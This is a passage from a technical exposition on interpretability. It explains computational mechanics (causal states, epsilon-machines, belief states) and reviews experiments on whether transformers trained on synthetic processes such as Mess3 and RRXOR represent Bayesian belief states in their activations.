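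In the main control, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept, such as rugby, into a part that combines 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and tried to change its answer with edits of equal size along each part. Edits along the first part put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the token directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

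The edits are equal in size, so size can't explain the difference. But the difference is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so what is left over should have little effect on them. Other results follow less directly from the method's definition. When the instructions told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" became the top reading at several layers. Without any instruction, target concepts almost never appeared.

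Gurnee and colleagues also compare some directions or components of a trained network with others in the same network, using random subspaces and a random attention head as baselines. Unlike average interpretability scores, these comparisons can show that the chosen directions or components have a special role, but not how much of the structure the same method would find in a network that had learned nothing.

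An untrained network would be a useful test of the token directions because it passes its input tokens along the residual stream, where a method that reads out words might pick them up. Some readings in Sonnet 4.5 would be hard to explain that way. While the model counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's answer.

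## How does computational mechanics define structure without choosing labels?

Computational mechanics is a theory of which differences between past sequences matter for predicting future ones. It identifies these differences using only the probabilities of the sequences, whereas the methods described so far start from a network's activations and require the analyst to decide what to look for, such as a variable, an algorithm or a dictionary of a certain size. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the basic ideas in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the main theorems in *Computational Mechanics* (1999). Since language models learn by predicting, the theory suggests what we might find inside them.

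### Sorting pasts by their futures

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a source that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its output might begin 011010010. Even if we start reading partway through and nothing marks which bits are random, we can still work out where the source is in its cycle from any three consecutive bits.

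| Last three tokens | What comes next | State |
|---|---|---|
| 010 or 011 | 0, then 1, then a random bit | A |
| 100 or 110 | 1, then a random bit, then 0 | B |
| 001 or 101 | a random bit, then 0, then 1 | C |

In computational mechanics, two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probability for every possible future. If $\overleftarrow{s}$ and $\overleftarrow{s}'$ are two pasts and $\overrightarrow{S}$ is the future, then

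$$\overleftarrow{s} \sim \overleftarrow{s}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{S} \mid \overleftarrow{s}) = P(\overrightarrow{S} \mid \overleftarrow{s}')$$

Each class of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*. Pasts that end in 010 and 011 belong to the same causal state, even though their last tokens differ. Pasts that end in 110 belong to a different state from those that end in 010, despite sharing their last two tokens. To find the classes, we group pasts by the probabilities they give for the next token, then split the groups by the probabilities for the next two tokens, and so on until no group splits further.

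The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the *epsilon-machine* of the process. Here A prints 0 and moves to B, B prints 1 and moves to C, and C prints either bit with probability 1/2 and moves to A. In any epsilon-machine, the current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state. This is because two pasts in the same causal state give the same probabilities for all futures, including those that begin with that token, so they still share a causal state after the token is added to both.

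The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of its causal states:

$$C_\mu = -\sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma) \log_2 P(\sigma)$$

Statistical complexity measures how much information about the past an optimal predictor of this kind stores on average. Our source is in each of its three states a third of the time, so its statistical complexity is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

### Why no rival does better

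*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that every prediction method sorts pasts into groups. For our source, a method that looks only at the last token sorts them into two groups, and one that looks at the last three tokens sorts them into six. Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states $\mathcal{S}$ with every other possible grouping $\mathcal{R}$.

They first prove that no grouping predicts better than the causal states. For the next $L$ tokens, whatever the value of $L$,

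$$H[\overrightarrow{S}^L \mid \mathcal{R}] \ge H[\overrightarrow{S}^L \mid \mathcal{S}]$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the group. A group can't tell us more about the future than the complete past does, because the past determines the group. The causal state tells us exactly as much as the complete past, because all the pasts in it give the same probabilities.

Any grouping of pasts that predicts as well as the causal states must be a subdivision of them, apart from pasts that have probability zero. Suppose a group instead mixed pasts from A with pasts from B. The next token is certain to be 0 in A and 1 in B, but someone who knew only the group would be unsure which to expect. Mixing pasts that give different predictions always increases the average uncertainty.

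Minimality and uniqueness follow from this. If $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ predicts as well as the causal states, then knowing the group in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ tells us the causal state, so

$$H[\hat{\mathcal{R}}] = H[\mathcal{S}] + H[\hat{\mathcal{R}} \mid \mathcal{S}]$$

The last term can't be negative, so no perfect predictor of this kind has a lower entropy than the causal states. If the entropies are equal, the last term is zero and the causal state also determines the group. The two groupings are then the same, except for the names of the groups and any pasts with probability zero. Sorting our source's pasts by their last three tokens gives an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. The extra bit is the value of the latest random bit, which doesn't help with prediction.

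The theorems give us strong reason to think that causal states are independent of labels. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout the data, the same pasts stay grouped together, and we don't have to decide what either token stands for. The grouping is therefore unchanged by the kind of relabelling that, in Ma and Kanai's account, undermines the claim "this gate computes AND".

Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they mean "causal" only in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. Suppose the record of our source ends in 001, so the source is about to print a random bit. If someone changes the middle 0 in the record to a 1, the record ends in 011, and a predictor that relies on it will predict a 0 with certainty, but the source will still print a random bit. The causal state describes what the tokens indicate about the future, which can differ from what would happen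 if we changed them, so claims about a mechanism still need interventions.

### Beliefs before certainty

The causal states in the table apply once we have seen enough tokens to tell which state the source is in. Someone who has seen none, or only one or two, has to work with probabilities. If we know how the source works, we can describe this person's knowledge with a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the source's hidden states. In our example the hidden states happen to be A, B and C.

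Let $\eta$ be the belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each token $x$, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the source prints $x$ and moves from one hidden state to another. In the order A, B, C, the matrices for our source are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

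After seeing $x$, an optimal observer's new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule plus the movement of the source. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose we start with no idea which state the source is in, so our belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and then see a 1. The source can't have been in A, which never prints 1. If it was in B, which always prints 1, it is now in C. If it was in C, which prints 1 half the time, it is now in A. The numerator is therefore (1/6, 0, 1/3), the denominator is 1/2, and the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3).

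Next we see a 0. The source was in A with probability 1/3, and A always prints 0 and moves to B. It was in C with probability 2/3, and C prints 0 half the time and moves to A. These two possibilities are equally likely, so our belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

| Tokens seen | Belief in A, B, C | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the next two are both 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
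| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

We give the next token the same probabilities before seeing any tokens, after seeing 1 then 0, and after seeing 0 then 1, but we give different probabilities to the token after it. If the next token is 0, the probability of another 0 is 1/3 in the first case, zero in the second and 1 in the third. An observer who kept only the next-token prediction would lose the information needed to predict the token after that.

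Shalizi and Crutchfield describe the causal states as optimal for the hardest prediction task, predicting futures of every length. To predict only the next $L$ tokens, we can merge pasts whose predictions differ only beyond those tokens. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* calls the resulting groups truncated causal states, and they are the simplest optimal predictors for that horizon. The structure is therefore defined partly by how far ahead we choose to predict.

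Our source has seven possible belief states. In three of them the observer is certain of A, B or C, and it always reaches one of these within three tokens. The other four are *transient*: the observer passes through them at the start and never returns. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes transient states as reflecting the computational effort of synchronising with the source. They are separate from the three causal states, which determine the source's statistical complexity.

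With other sources, the observer never becomes certain which hidden state the source is in. Shai and colleagues describe a process called Mess3 that has only three hidden states, but its belief states form a fractal. Predicting a process may therefore require infinitely many causal states even when a few hidden states can generate it. The minimality theorem doesn't rule out these smaller generators because it applies only to groupings of pasts.

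### Beliefs without hidden states

Belief states seem to bring back the analyst's choices, because they are distributions over hidden states that somebody has to specify. Two analysts may write down different hidden states for the same process. But the predictions that follow from a belief are sums of its entries, each with a fixed weight. For the belief $(a, b, c)$ about our source,

$$P(0) = a + \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad P(00) = \tfrac{c}{2}$$

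Solving these equations gives $a = P(0) - P(00)$ and $c = 2P(00)$, and $b$ is whatever remains. The belief is therefore a linear recoding of two predictions about tokens, which anyone who knows the process can calculate without mentioning hidden states.

If another analyst divides C into two copies that behave identically, her beliefs have four entries instead of three, but her predictions don't depend on how the probability of C is shared between the copies. In *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, Riechers and Elliott (2025) give a general way to determine whether two models of a process produce the same observable behaviour, by first converting each model to a standard form.

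### The alphabet and the scale

Computational mechanics defines causal states over sequences of tokens, so someone must first decide what counts as a token. This decision can create or remove structure. Suppose we cut our source's output into groups of three, beginning at the start of a cycle, and treat each group as one token. Each token then covers a full cycle and is either 010 or 011, at random with equal probability. Past tokens don't help predict future ones, so there is one causal state, and the statistical complexity falls from 1.58 bits to zero, even though the source hasn't changed.

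Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, discuss this dependence in physics, where an observer might describe a gas by its temperature or by the positions and velocities of all its molecules. They argue that the observer chooses what to measure and predict, because "Nature has no preferred questions", and that the system's dynamics then determine the causal states. Different measurements usually lead to different causal states.

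They calculate that a cubic centimetre of argon has a statistical complexity of 33.3 bits if we measure only its internal energy once a millisecond, but about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits if we track the complete state of its molecules every nanosecond. Both descriptions are correct, and neither set of causal states is uniquely right for argon.

Shalizi and Moore offer a reason to prefer some descriptions. They divide the information that the past gives about the future by the statistical complexity. The result is the share of the stored information that is useful for prediction, which is 87% for the internal energy (28.9 of 33.3 bits) and about 50% for the molecules. They say that a coarser description *emerges* from a finer one when the coarser one has the higher share. This is another possible way to choose the grain of a computation, but it still depends on how often we measure. Shalizi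 and Moore acknowledge that they compare the two descriptions at different intervals. At the longer interval, the share for the molecules would be close to zero.

Choosing an alphabet is less of a problem when we study what a language model must do to predict text, because its developers fix the tokens before training. But if we look for the causal states of the activations, we have to choose the alphabet ourselves by deciding which activations to record and how finely to distinguish their values.

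### The boundary and the direction of time

*Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions*, an informal essay, proposes that two patterns of firing in a brain are the same computational state if they constrain the brain's future in similar ways. This applies the idea behind causal states to a physical system without an outside interpreter. The essay also raises the objection that we could draw the boundary around a single neuron, the whole brain, or the brain and a calculator, and each system would have its own states.

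*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can't settle such questions from the data alone. It proves that any process that produces two streams of tokens can be described as two agents responding to each other. Roughly, we can write the probability of the whole history as a product of alternating steps, in which each agent's next action depends on everything so far, and treat each agent's steps as its behaviour. We also have to decide which agent acts first.

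We can therefore describe the same process as one system or two, and the descriptions can differ greatly in size. If each agent has three memory states and the second agent has three possible actions, a joint belief takes up to $3 \times 3 \times 3 - 1 = 26$ dimensions. If the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, we can track them separately in $3 + (3 \times 3) - 2 = 10$ dimensions without losing information. Ehrlich and colleagues report that using a coarser alphabet can eliminate this reduction, so the choices of boundary and alphabet affect each other.

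Shalizi and Crutchfield avoid the question of inputs by assuming that prediction uses only the process's own past. For a chatbot, we can keep this assumption by treating the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, but an optimal predictor then needs information about the user as well as the assistant. Or we can treat the user's messages as inputs and predict only the assistant's responses. Which pasts count as equivalent depends on this choice.

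Computational mechanics also requires a direction of time. Suppose a waiter records each customer's main course and then their wine. Fish, beef and pasta are equally common. Everyone who has fish orders white wine, everyone who has beef orders red, and people who have pasta are equally likely to order either.

| Direction of reading | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | after fish, after beef, after pasta, after any wine | 1.79 bits |
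| Backwards | after white, after red, after any main course | 1.5 bits |

We have to distinguish all three dishes when reading forwards, because they give different predictions about the wine, but only the two wines when reading backwards. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that the causal states and the statistical complexity can differ between the two directions, and they regard this difference as a fundamental property of a process. The past and the future of the waiter's notes share only 1.33 bits of information, which is less than the statistical complexity in either direction. An optimal predictor may therefore have to store more information than it can give us about the future. A standard language model is trained to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so the forward direction is the relevant one.

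### The class of models

We must also choose how to represent the states. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, such as the three-state model of our source, a belief is a probability mixture over a fixed list of hidden states. With three states, all possible beliefs lie in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compares these classical models with two broader classes.

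A quantum model stores its memory in a quantum system. The smallest such system is a qubit, whose state can be described by three numbers that give a point in a ball. Every point on the surface of the ball is a state of maximal certainty, so there are infinitely many such states instead of a finite list. A *generalised* hidden Markov model uses the same update formula but doesn't require the entries of a belief to be probabilities. It requires only that every sequence of tokens have a nonnegative probability.

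Riechers and colleagues cite proofs that each broader class of models can generate more processes with finite resources. Some processes need infinitely many hidden states in a classical model but only one qubit in a quantum model. Others have a finite-dimensional generalised model but no finite quantum model. The comparison only holds for finite models, since a classical model with infinitely many states can generate any process.

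The tokens are ordinary in all these cases, and no part of the network has to be a quantum system. A network's activations are lists of real numbers, which don't have to represent probabilities over a list of hidden states. An analyst who considered only classical models might conclude that a process requires unlimited memory, or look for a triangle in the activations when the beliefs form a disc.

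This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, because the process determines which pasts are equivalent, whatever model we use to describe it. The class of models affects how many dimensions we need to represent the causal states, and so how complex the process appears. Claims about the smallest possible representation should therefore specify which models they cover.

### From the process to the network

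Even if we settle all these choices, the theorems are about the process that generates the data and what optimal prediction of it requires, not about a network trained on the data. Such a network may predict badly, and then it can merge pasts that belong to different causal states. For example, if a network used only the last token from our source, its best prediction would give 0 a probability of 1/3 after a 0 and 2/3 after a 1. It could never detect that the source had reached A.

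Networks may also tend to learn representations that make their predictions less than optimal. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) considers data from five sources whose outputs are combined into single tokens. Representing a joint belief about all five sources takes 242 dimensions, while a separate belief about each takes only 10 in total. Separate beliefs lose information unless the sources are independent given the tokens. The paper reports that transformers tend to learn the separate beliefs early in training even when this makes their predictions worse.

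A network that predicts perfectly can also differ from the epsilon-machine by keeping more information than it needs. For example, it could store the last three tokens from our source and look up the answer in a table with six rows. It would make the same predictions as a network that tracked only A, B and C. A transformer in particular does not need a compact running state, since it can look back at earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction.

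The theorems guarantee that we could work out the causal state from what a perfect predictor stores, because it never groups together pasts from different causal states. But this guarantee is weak, since even an untrained transformer's activations almost always determine its input, and a probe of unlimited complexity could work out the causal state from those too. The theorems don't cover how a network stores this information or whether the network uses it.

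The theory's main advantage for interpretability is that it can provide a hypothesis before anyone looks at the activations. The process and the form of the model determine the positions of the belief states relative to one another. We can then test whether a linear map places the activations at those positions for inputs it hasn't seen. Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that trained transformers would pass this test, which the uniqueness theorem alone gives no reason to expect.

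## Do transformers contain the belief states that the theory predicts?

Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested their prediction by training small transformers on simple processes for which they could calculate every belief state in advance. For one process, the linear map from activations to beliefs produced almost exactly the fractal that the theory predicted. It is less clear whether this means the network tracks beliefs, partly because an untrained network does surprisingly well on the same kind of test.

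### A fractal in a plane

The process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state mostly prints one of the tokens. With the settings that Shai, Marzen and colleagues used, state 1 prints A 77% of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90% of the time. An observer can therefore never be certain which state the process is in. The update formula from computational mechanics gives these beliefs:

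| Tokens seen | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.67 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.35 |
| B, B | 0.013, 0.975, 0.013 | 0.12 |

The last two rows end in the same token but give different beliefs, because the earlier token still counts as evidence.

Each token maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner. The next token does the same to the result, so the possible beliefs form a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

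The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and it read up to ten tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues ran it on every possible sequence, recorded the activations $a$ after the last layer, and used linear regression to fit

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

where $b$ is the belief that the theory assigns to the sequence. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only two dimensions, so the regression picks out a plane in the 64-dimensional space. The activations, projected onto this plane, formed the fractal.

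To check that the fractal was not an artifact of the regression, Shai, Marzen and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, pairing each activation vector with the belief for some other sequence. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data, tested it on the rest, and found a similar error. When they repeated the analysis at several stages of training, the fractal emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved.

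The shuffled control is weaker than it looks because an untrained network could pass it. The latest token determines much of the belief, and even random parameters usually give different tokens different activations. Ehrlich and colleagues measured this effect in a similar transformer that predicts two interacting processes, one of them based on Mess3. In one version of the experiment, a linear probe explained at least 83% of the variance in the beliefs about each process before training ($R^2 \ge 0.83$) and at least 99.8% after. Probes for shuffled beliefs explained almost nothing at either stage.

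The held-out test doesn't solve this problem either, because most held-out sequences share their last few tokens with sequences used for the fit. Comparing stages of training is more useful. In Ehrlich and colleagues' experiment, training reduced the unexplained share from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less, so it gave the network something it lacked before.

### What the network has to output anyway

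Mess3 has another weakness as a test. If $a$ is the belief in state 1, the probability that the next token is A is

$$P(A) = 0.114 + 0.659\,a$$

and the same holds for the other two states and tokens. Anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can therefore work out the belief. A network that predicts Mess3 well must have this information at its last layer, whether or not it does anything we would call tracking a hidden state.

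The result still isn't trivial, because the output step needs the logarithms of the probabilities, and a linear map to the logarithms doesn't guarantee a linear map to the probabilities. But Mess3 can't test the theory's distinctive claim, which is that a good predictor keeps differences that don't yet affect the next token.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore used a second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It repeatedly generates two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. To an observer who knows where the process is in its cycle and has just seen the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But she has to remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction.

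The regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the last, where a network no longer needs to keep such differences. It worked only when Shai, Marzen and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one vector.

They then measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but only weakly matched the distances between the next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$), which shows that the regression had found more than next-token predictions. However, they seem to have measured the distances after the regression had mapped the activations as close as possible to the true beliefs. If so, the 0.95 is mainly evidence that the regression fitted well.

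The regression also had a lot of freedom to fit the data, because RRXOR allows at most 512 different ten-bit sequences and the joined vector contains at least 256 numbers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues show shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3. For RRXOR, they show that the fit improved as the network's predictions improved, which is some evidence that training produced the structure.

### Does anything read the joined vector?

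The analyst combines the activations from all layers, but no component of a transformer reads them all at once. For example, an attention head in the third layer can read the second layer's output at earlier positions, and a head in the fourth layer can read the third layer's output.

Together, though, the heads can read nearly all of the pieces. At later positions, different heads may use parts of the belief from different layers. The joined vector is then a fair description of what a position makes available to the rest of the network, even though it never exists in one place. Testing whether the heads use it this way requires interventions.

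Shai, Marzen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a network's activations to contain information about the belief states. A recurrent network carries all its information about the past in a single state, so perfect prediction requires that state to distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures. The researchers acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can access earlier tokens again. They also cite a transformer, with parameters Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear representation. If trained networks do represent the beliefs linearly, that is a result of training and could not have been derived from a theorem about optimal prediction.

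### Counting dimensions

A regression can succeed even if the belief states are a small part of what a layer contains. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues investigated what makes up most of the activations.

Three of the five hidden processes in the data were versions of Mess3, and two were Bloch Walks, which have no finite classical model. Each combination of the five processes' symbols had its own token, giving $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens. The transformer was trained only on sequences of these tokens, with no indication that each token combined five symbols.

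Separate beliefs about the processes need 10 dimensions in total, while a joint belief, which can also record connections between the processes, needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues counted the dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Their count was the number of these directions needed to account for 95% of the variance.

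| | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Predicted, separate beliefs | 10 |
| Predicted, joint belief | 135 |
| Untrained network | about 100 |
| Trained network | 11 |

Results were similar with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room for the joint belief. The network also kept the beliefs separate when each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it, as long as the tokens contained enough information to update each belief independently.

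This is better evidence than a regression because the analysis never uses the belief states or fits the activations to a target. The number could therefore have taken any value, and it is very different in an untrained network. A regression probe already scores 0.83 before training, compared with 0.998 after, so the prediction has much less chance of failing that test.

The count still depends on the analyst's choice of a 95% threshold, and it may exclude a direction that has little variance but matters a great deal to the output. Ehrlich and colleagues add that one can't tell from variance how many features a layer stores in superposition. The count also doesn't identify what the dimensions contain, so the regression is still needed to show that they hold the five beliefs.

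Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues also examined where the beliefs lie in the network's activations. They varied the symbols of one process while holding the others fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. Before training, the directions for different processes overlapped heavily. After training, the two main directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others.

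There is a simpler explanation that the count can't exclude. As with Mess3 alone, the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of that process's next symbol, as Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues acknowledge. If $z_n$ is the next symbol from process $n$ and the processes are independent, then the next token $x$ has

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \log p_n(z_n)$$

A transformer's output step computes logarithms by adding contributions from different directions, so a network can produce the right answer by adding five separate parts. These logarithms need two dimensions for each process with three symbols and up to three for each process with four, for a total of at most 12. We therefore can't tell from a count of 11 dimensions whether the network stores beliefs or prepares its output.

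### Separate beliefs when they cost accuracy

A network might keep beliefs separate only because doing so doesn't make its predictions worse. To test this, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes the five beliefs depend on one another. If a token looks very unlikely given what we believe about the first process, it is probably a random replacement, so we should also trust it less as evidence about the other four. A network that keeps the beliefs separate can't represent these connections, so it predicts less accurately.

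The networks still started with separate beliefs. Even when half the tokens were random, the networks reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and only later used more. With little noise, they stayed near 10. The paper interprets this as a built-in tendency to divide the world into parts.

The order of learning fits that interpretation, but it also fits a more modest one. Predicting each process separately brings the largest improvement, and modeling the connections between them adds less. A network that learns gradually would probably learn the separate processes first, particularly when its output step already adds separate parts. Simpler recurrent networks partly showed the same tendency, so it may not be specific to transformers.

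Ehrlich and colleagues derived a more surprising prediction, that a network may need a larger representation when it sees less. They simulated two agents that respond to each other's symbols. An observer who sees both agents' symbols can keep a separate belief about each agent, and needs 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. An observer who sees only one agent's symbols has to track both agents together, because the hidden symbols could have affected either agent in several ways. In the case the researchers worked through in detail, this takes 22 dimensions.

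They trained networks on five versions of this process. The networks that saw everything used an average of 16 dimensions, and those that saw only one agent used 27 or 28. In all ten comparisons within a version, the network that saw only one agent used more dimensions than the one that saw everything. There is no other obvious reason to expect this, so it is good evidence for the theory. But 16 is twice the predicted number, and the results varied widely, from 10 to 21 with full information and from 12 to 42 without it.

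The number of dimensions matched the prediction much better for a group of agents based on Mess3 that pass messages around a circle. With three, four and five agents, the count was within one of the prediction for separate beliefs, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions.

### Dense beliefs and sparse dictionaries

If networks store beliefs like these, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may describe them badly. After seeing a single A, an observer of Mess3 gives all three states some probability and continues to do so whatever tokens follow, so the belief has no sparse description.

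Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some SAE latents are active on a large share of inputs. They also question whether features overlap only because a layer has too few dimensions. Within the plane for one process, two sequences that lead to similar predictions have similar activations. That overlap carries information, so keeping it would be useful even if the network had unlimited dimensions.

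An SAE could still reconstruct such a plane by using many latents that each cover a small region of it, as the crosscoder did with the curve for counting characters. An analyst who looked at the latents one at a time would see a list of categories and might not notice that they formed a triangle.

### How attention updates a belief

None of these results shows how the network computes a belief. The update formula processes tokens in order, and each step uses the result of the previous one. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel and adds up contributions from earlier tokens, so it can't follow the formula directly.

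As a simplified example, suppose a layer starts from equal probabilities for the three states of Mess3 and adds a fixed shift for each token. Token A alone shifts the belief from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to (0.850, 0.075, 0.075), and token B alone shifts it to (0.075, 0.850, 0.075). For the sequence A, B, we shrink A's shift by 15%, because information about the state fades by that much in one step, and then add B's shift. This gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). A probability can't be negative, so something else in the network has to correct the sum.

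In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) changed the equations for optimal prediction to account for this limit on attention. They report that the modified equations predict many details of trained transformers, including how strongly each position attends to earlier ones, the vectors that the attention heads add, and the vectors for the tokens. They describe the result as a parallel version of partial Bayesian inference.

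This result goes further than finding beliefs in the last layer, because a network could represent the correct beliefs there and still not match the predicted attention pattern. Shai, Marzen and colleagues had said they didn't yet know whether the network contains something like a circuit for Bayesian updating. The result also shows that the theory of optimal prediction alone can't predict the patterns inside the network. The data determine the correct beliefs, but the patterns also depend on how attention works, so we shouldn't expect exact beliefs at every layer.

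### Editing one belief at a time

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the network uses the beliefs by changing them, which they call *belief patching*. They used the network that predicts two interacting processes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a linear map from the beliefs about both processes to the activations after the last layer.
2. Choose one process, $f$, and take the belief about it from a different sequence.
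3. Add to the activations the change that the map associates with swapping the old belief for the new one.
4. Compare the network's next-token probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair of beliefs.

If $E_f$ is the part of the map for process $f$, the edit to the activations $h$ is

$$h' = h + E_f\,(b'_f - b_f)$$

The edit moved the network's output about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new beliefs. Many of these pairs of beliefs never arise together from a real sequence, so the network can't have memorised the answers. Partial edits also worked. When the edit stopped halfway between the old belief and the new one, the output was at least 16 times closer to the halfway prediction than to the prediction for either the old or the new belief.

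Step 1 maps beliefs to activations, and the choice of direction turned out to be crucial. Ehrlich and colleagues found that edits could fail when they were based on an ordinary probe, which maps activations to beliefs. Such a probe sometimes relies on directions in activation space that track the belief closely but have little effect on the output. A probe can therefore correctly detect that a network represents a belief but identify the wrong directions for changing it.

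The method failed for some processes. When one of the two processes was a simple two-state source called SNS, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases. In the fourth, the edit moved the network further from the target, for a score of −41%. Adjusting the edit to leave the encoding of the other belief unchanged raised this only to 14%. The encodings also overlapped in the successful cases, so overlap doesn't explain the failures, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

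The successful edits change the activations after the last layer and at the last position, when only a rescaling step and the output step remain. They show that the output step turns the encoded beliefs into predictions, but they can't show that the network uses one belief to work out the next, because no later tokens follow.

We could test that with RRXOR by editing the network's memory of the first bit in a cycle, giving it the second bit, and checking whether its prediction for the third changes from 0 to 1. The edit would have to cover several layers at once, so it would also help show whether the joined vector is more than the analyst's construction.

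### Cases that training leaves out

The theory specifies which differences a predictor must keep to do well on its training data, but not what a network will do with cases that the training never covered. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) designed an experiment to address this gap in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes via a Context-Invariant Mechanism*.

Mohammadpour and Franke's data consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a "parent" variable, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two stand for its "children", each of which takes the parent's value with probability $p$. There are three contexts, with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each context has its own six symbols. In one context, they never trained the network to predict the parent after it had seen both children.

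An ideal observer adds up the evidence from the children. When $p = 0.8$, a single plus makes the odds 4 to 1 that the parent is also plus. Two pluses make them 16 to 1, or about 94%, and a plus and a minus cancel out. In terms of log-odds, each child contributes

$$\pm \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Computational mechanics treats these as different states because they lead to different predictions about the parent. But in the context that the training left incomplete, a network that guessed after seeing two children would have the same training loss as one that applied Bayes' rule. Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that an analysis based on an ideal learner doesn't predict which of these networks we will get.

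The experiment used 45 networks, each with only 4,051 parameters. The networks' errors on the missing cases were about ten times larger than their overall errors, but far smaller than those of a random baseline. The networks had apparently carried over a method from the other two contexts.

The token vectors suggest how this happens. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the networks used one direction to separate plus from minus in every context, and another to separate parents from children. A mechanism that adds evidence along the shared direction will also work for symbols it has never had to combine. Mohammadpour and Franke also report that editing the belief inside the network changed its output as Bayes' rule predicts.

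The theory doesn't cover how the network encodes similar tokens, which we would have needed to know to predict this success. This matters for any practical use of belief states, because people usually want to know how a model will behave on inputs unlike those it has seen.

### From synthetic data to language

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the process themselves, so they could calculate the right belief for every sequence. Nobody can do this for English. Shai, Marzen and colleagues also point out that a full belief about language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could store it only in compressed form.

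Othello shows what a compressed form might look like. In a game of random legal play, the board and the player to move determine the probabilities of all future moves, so the theory predicts that Othello-GPT should keep track of both, and it seems to. The network could not have a separate dimension for every possible board, but it needs only 128 dimensions to represent three options for each of 64 squares if it stores the squares separately. This loses no information because the moves played determine the board exactly. In language, the preceding text rarely determines the underlying state with such certainty, and nobody has a list of the variables that would correspond to the squares.

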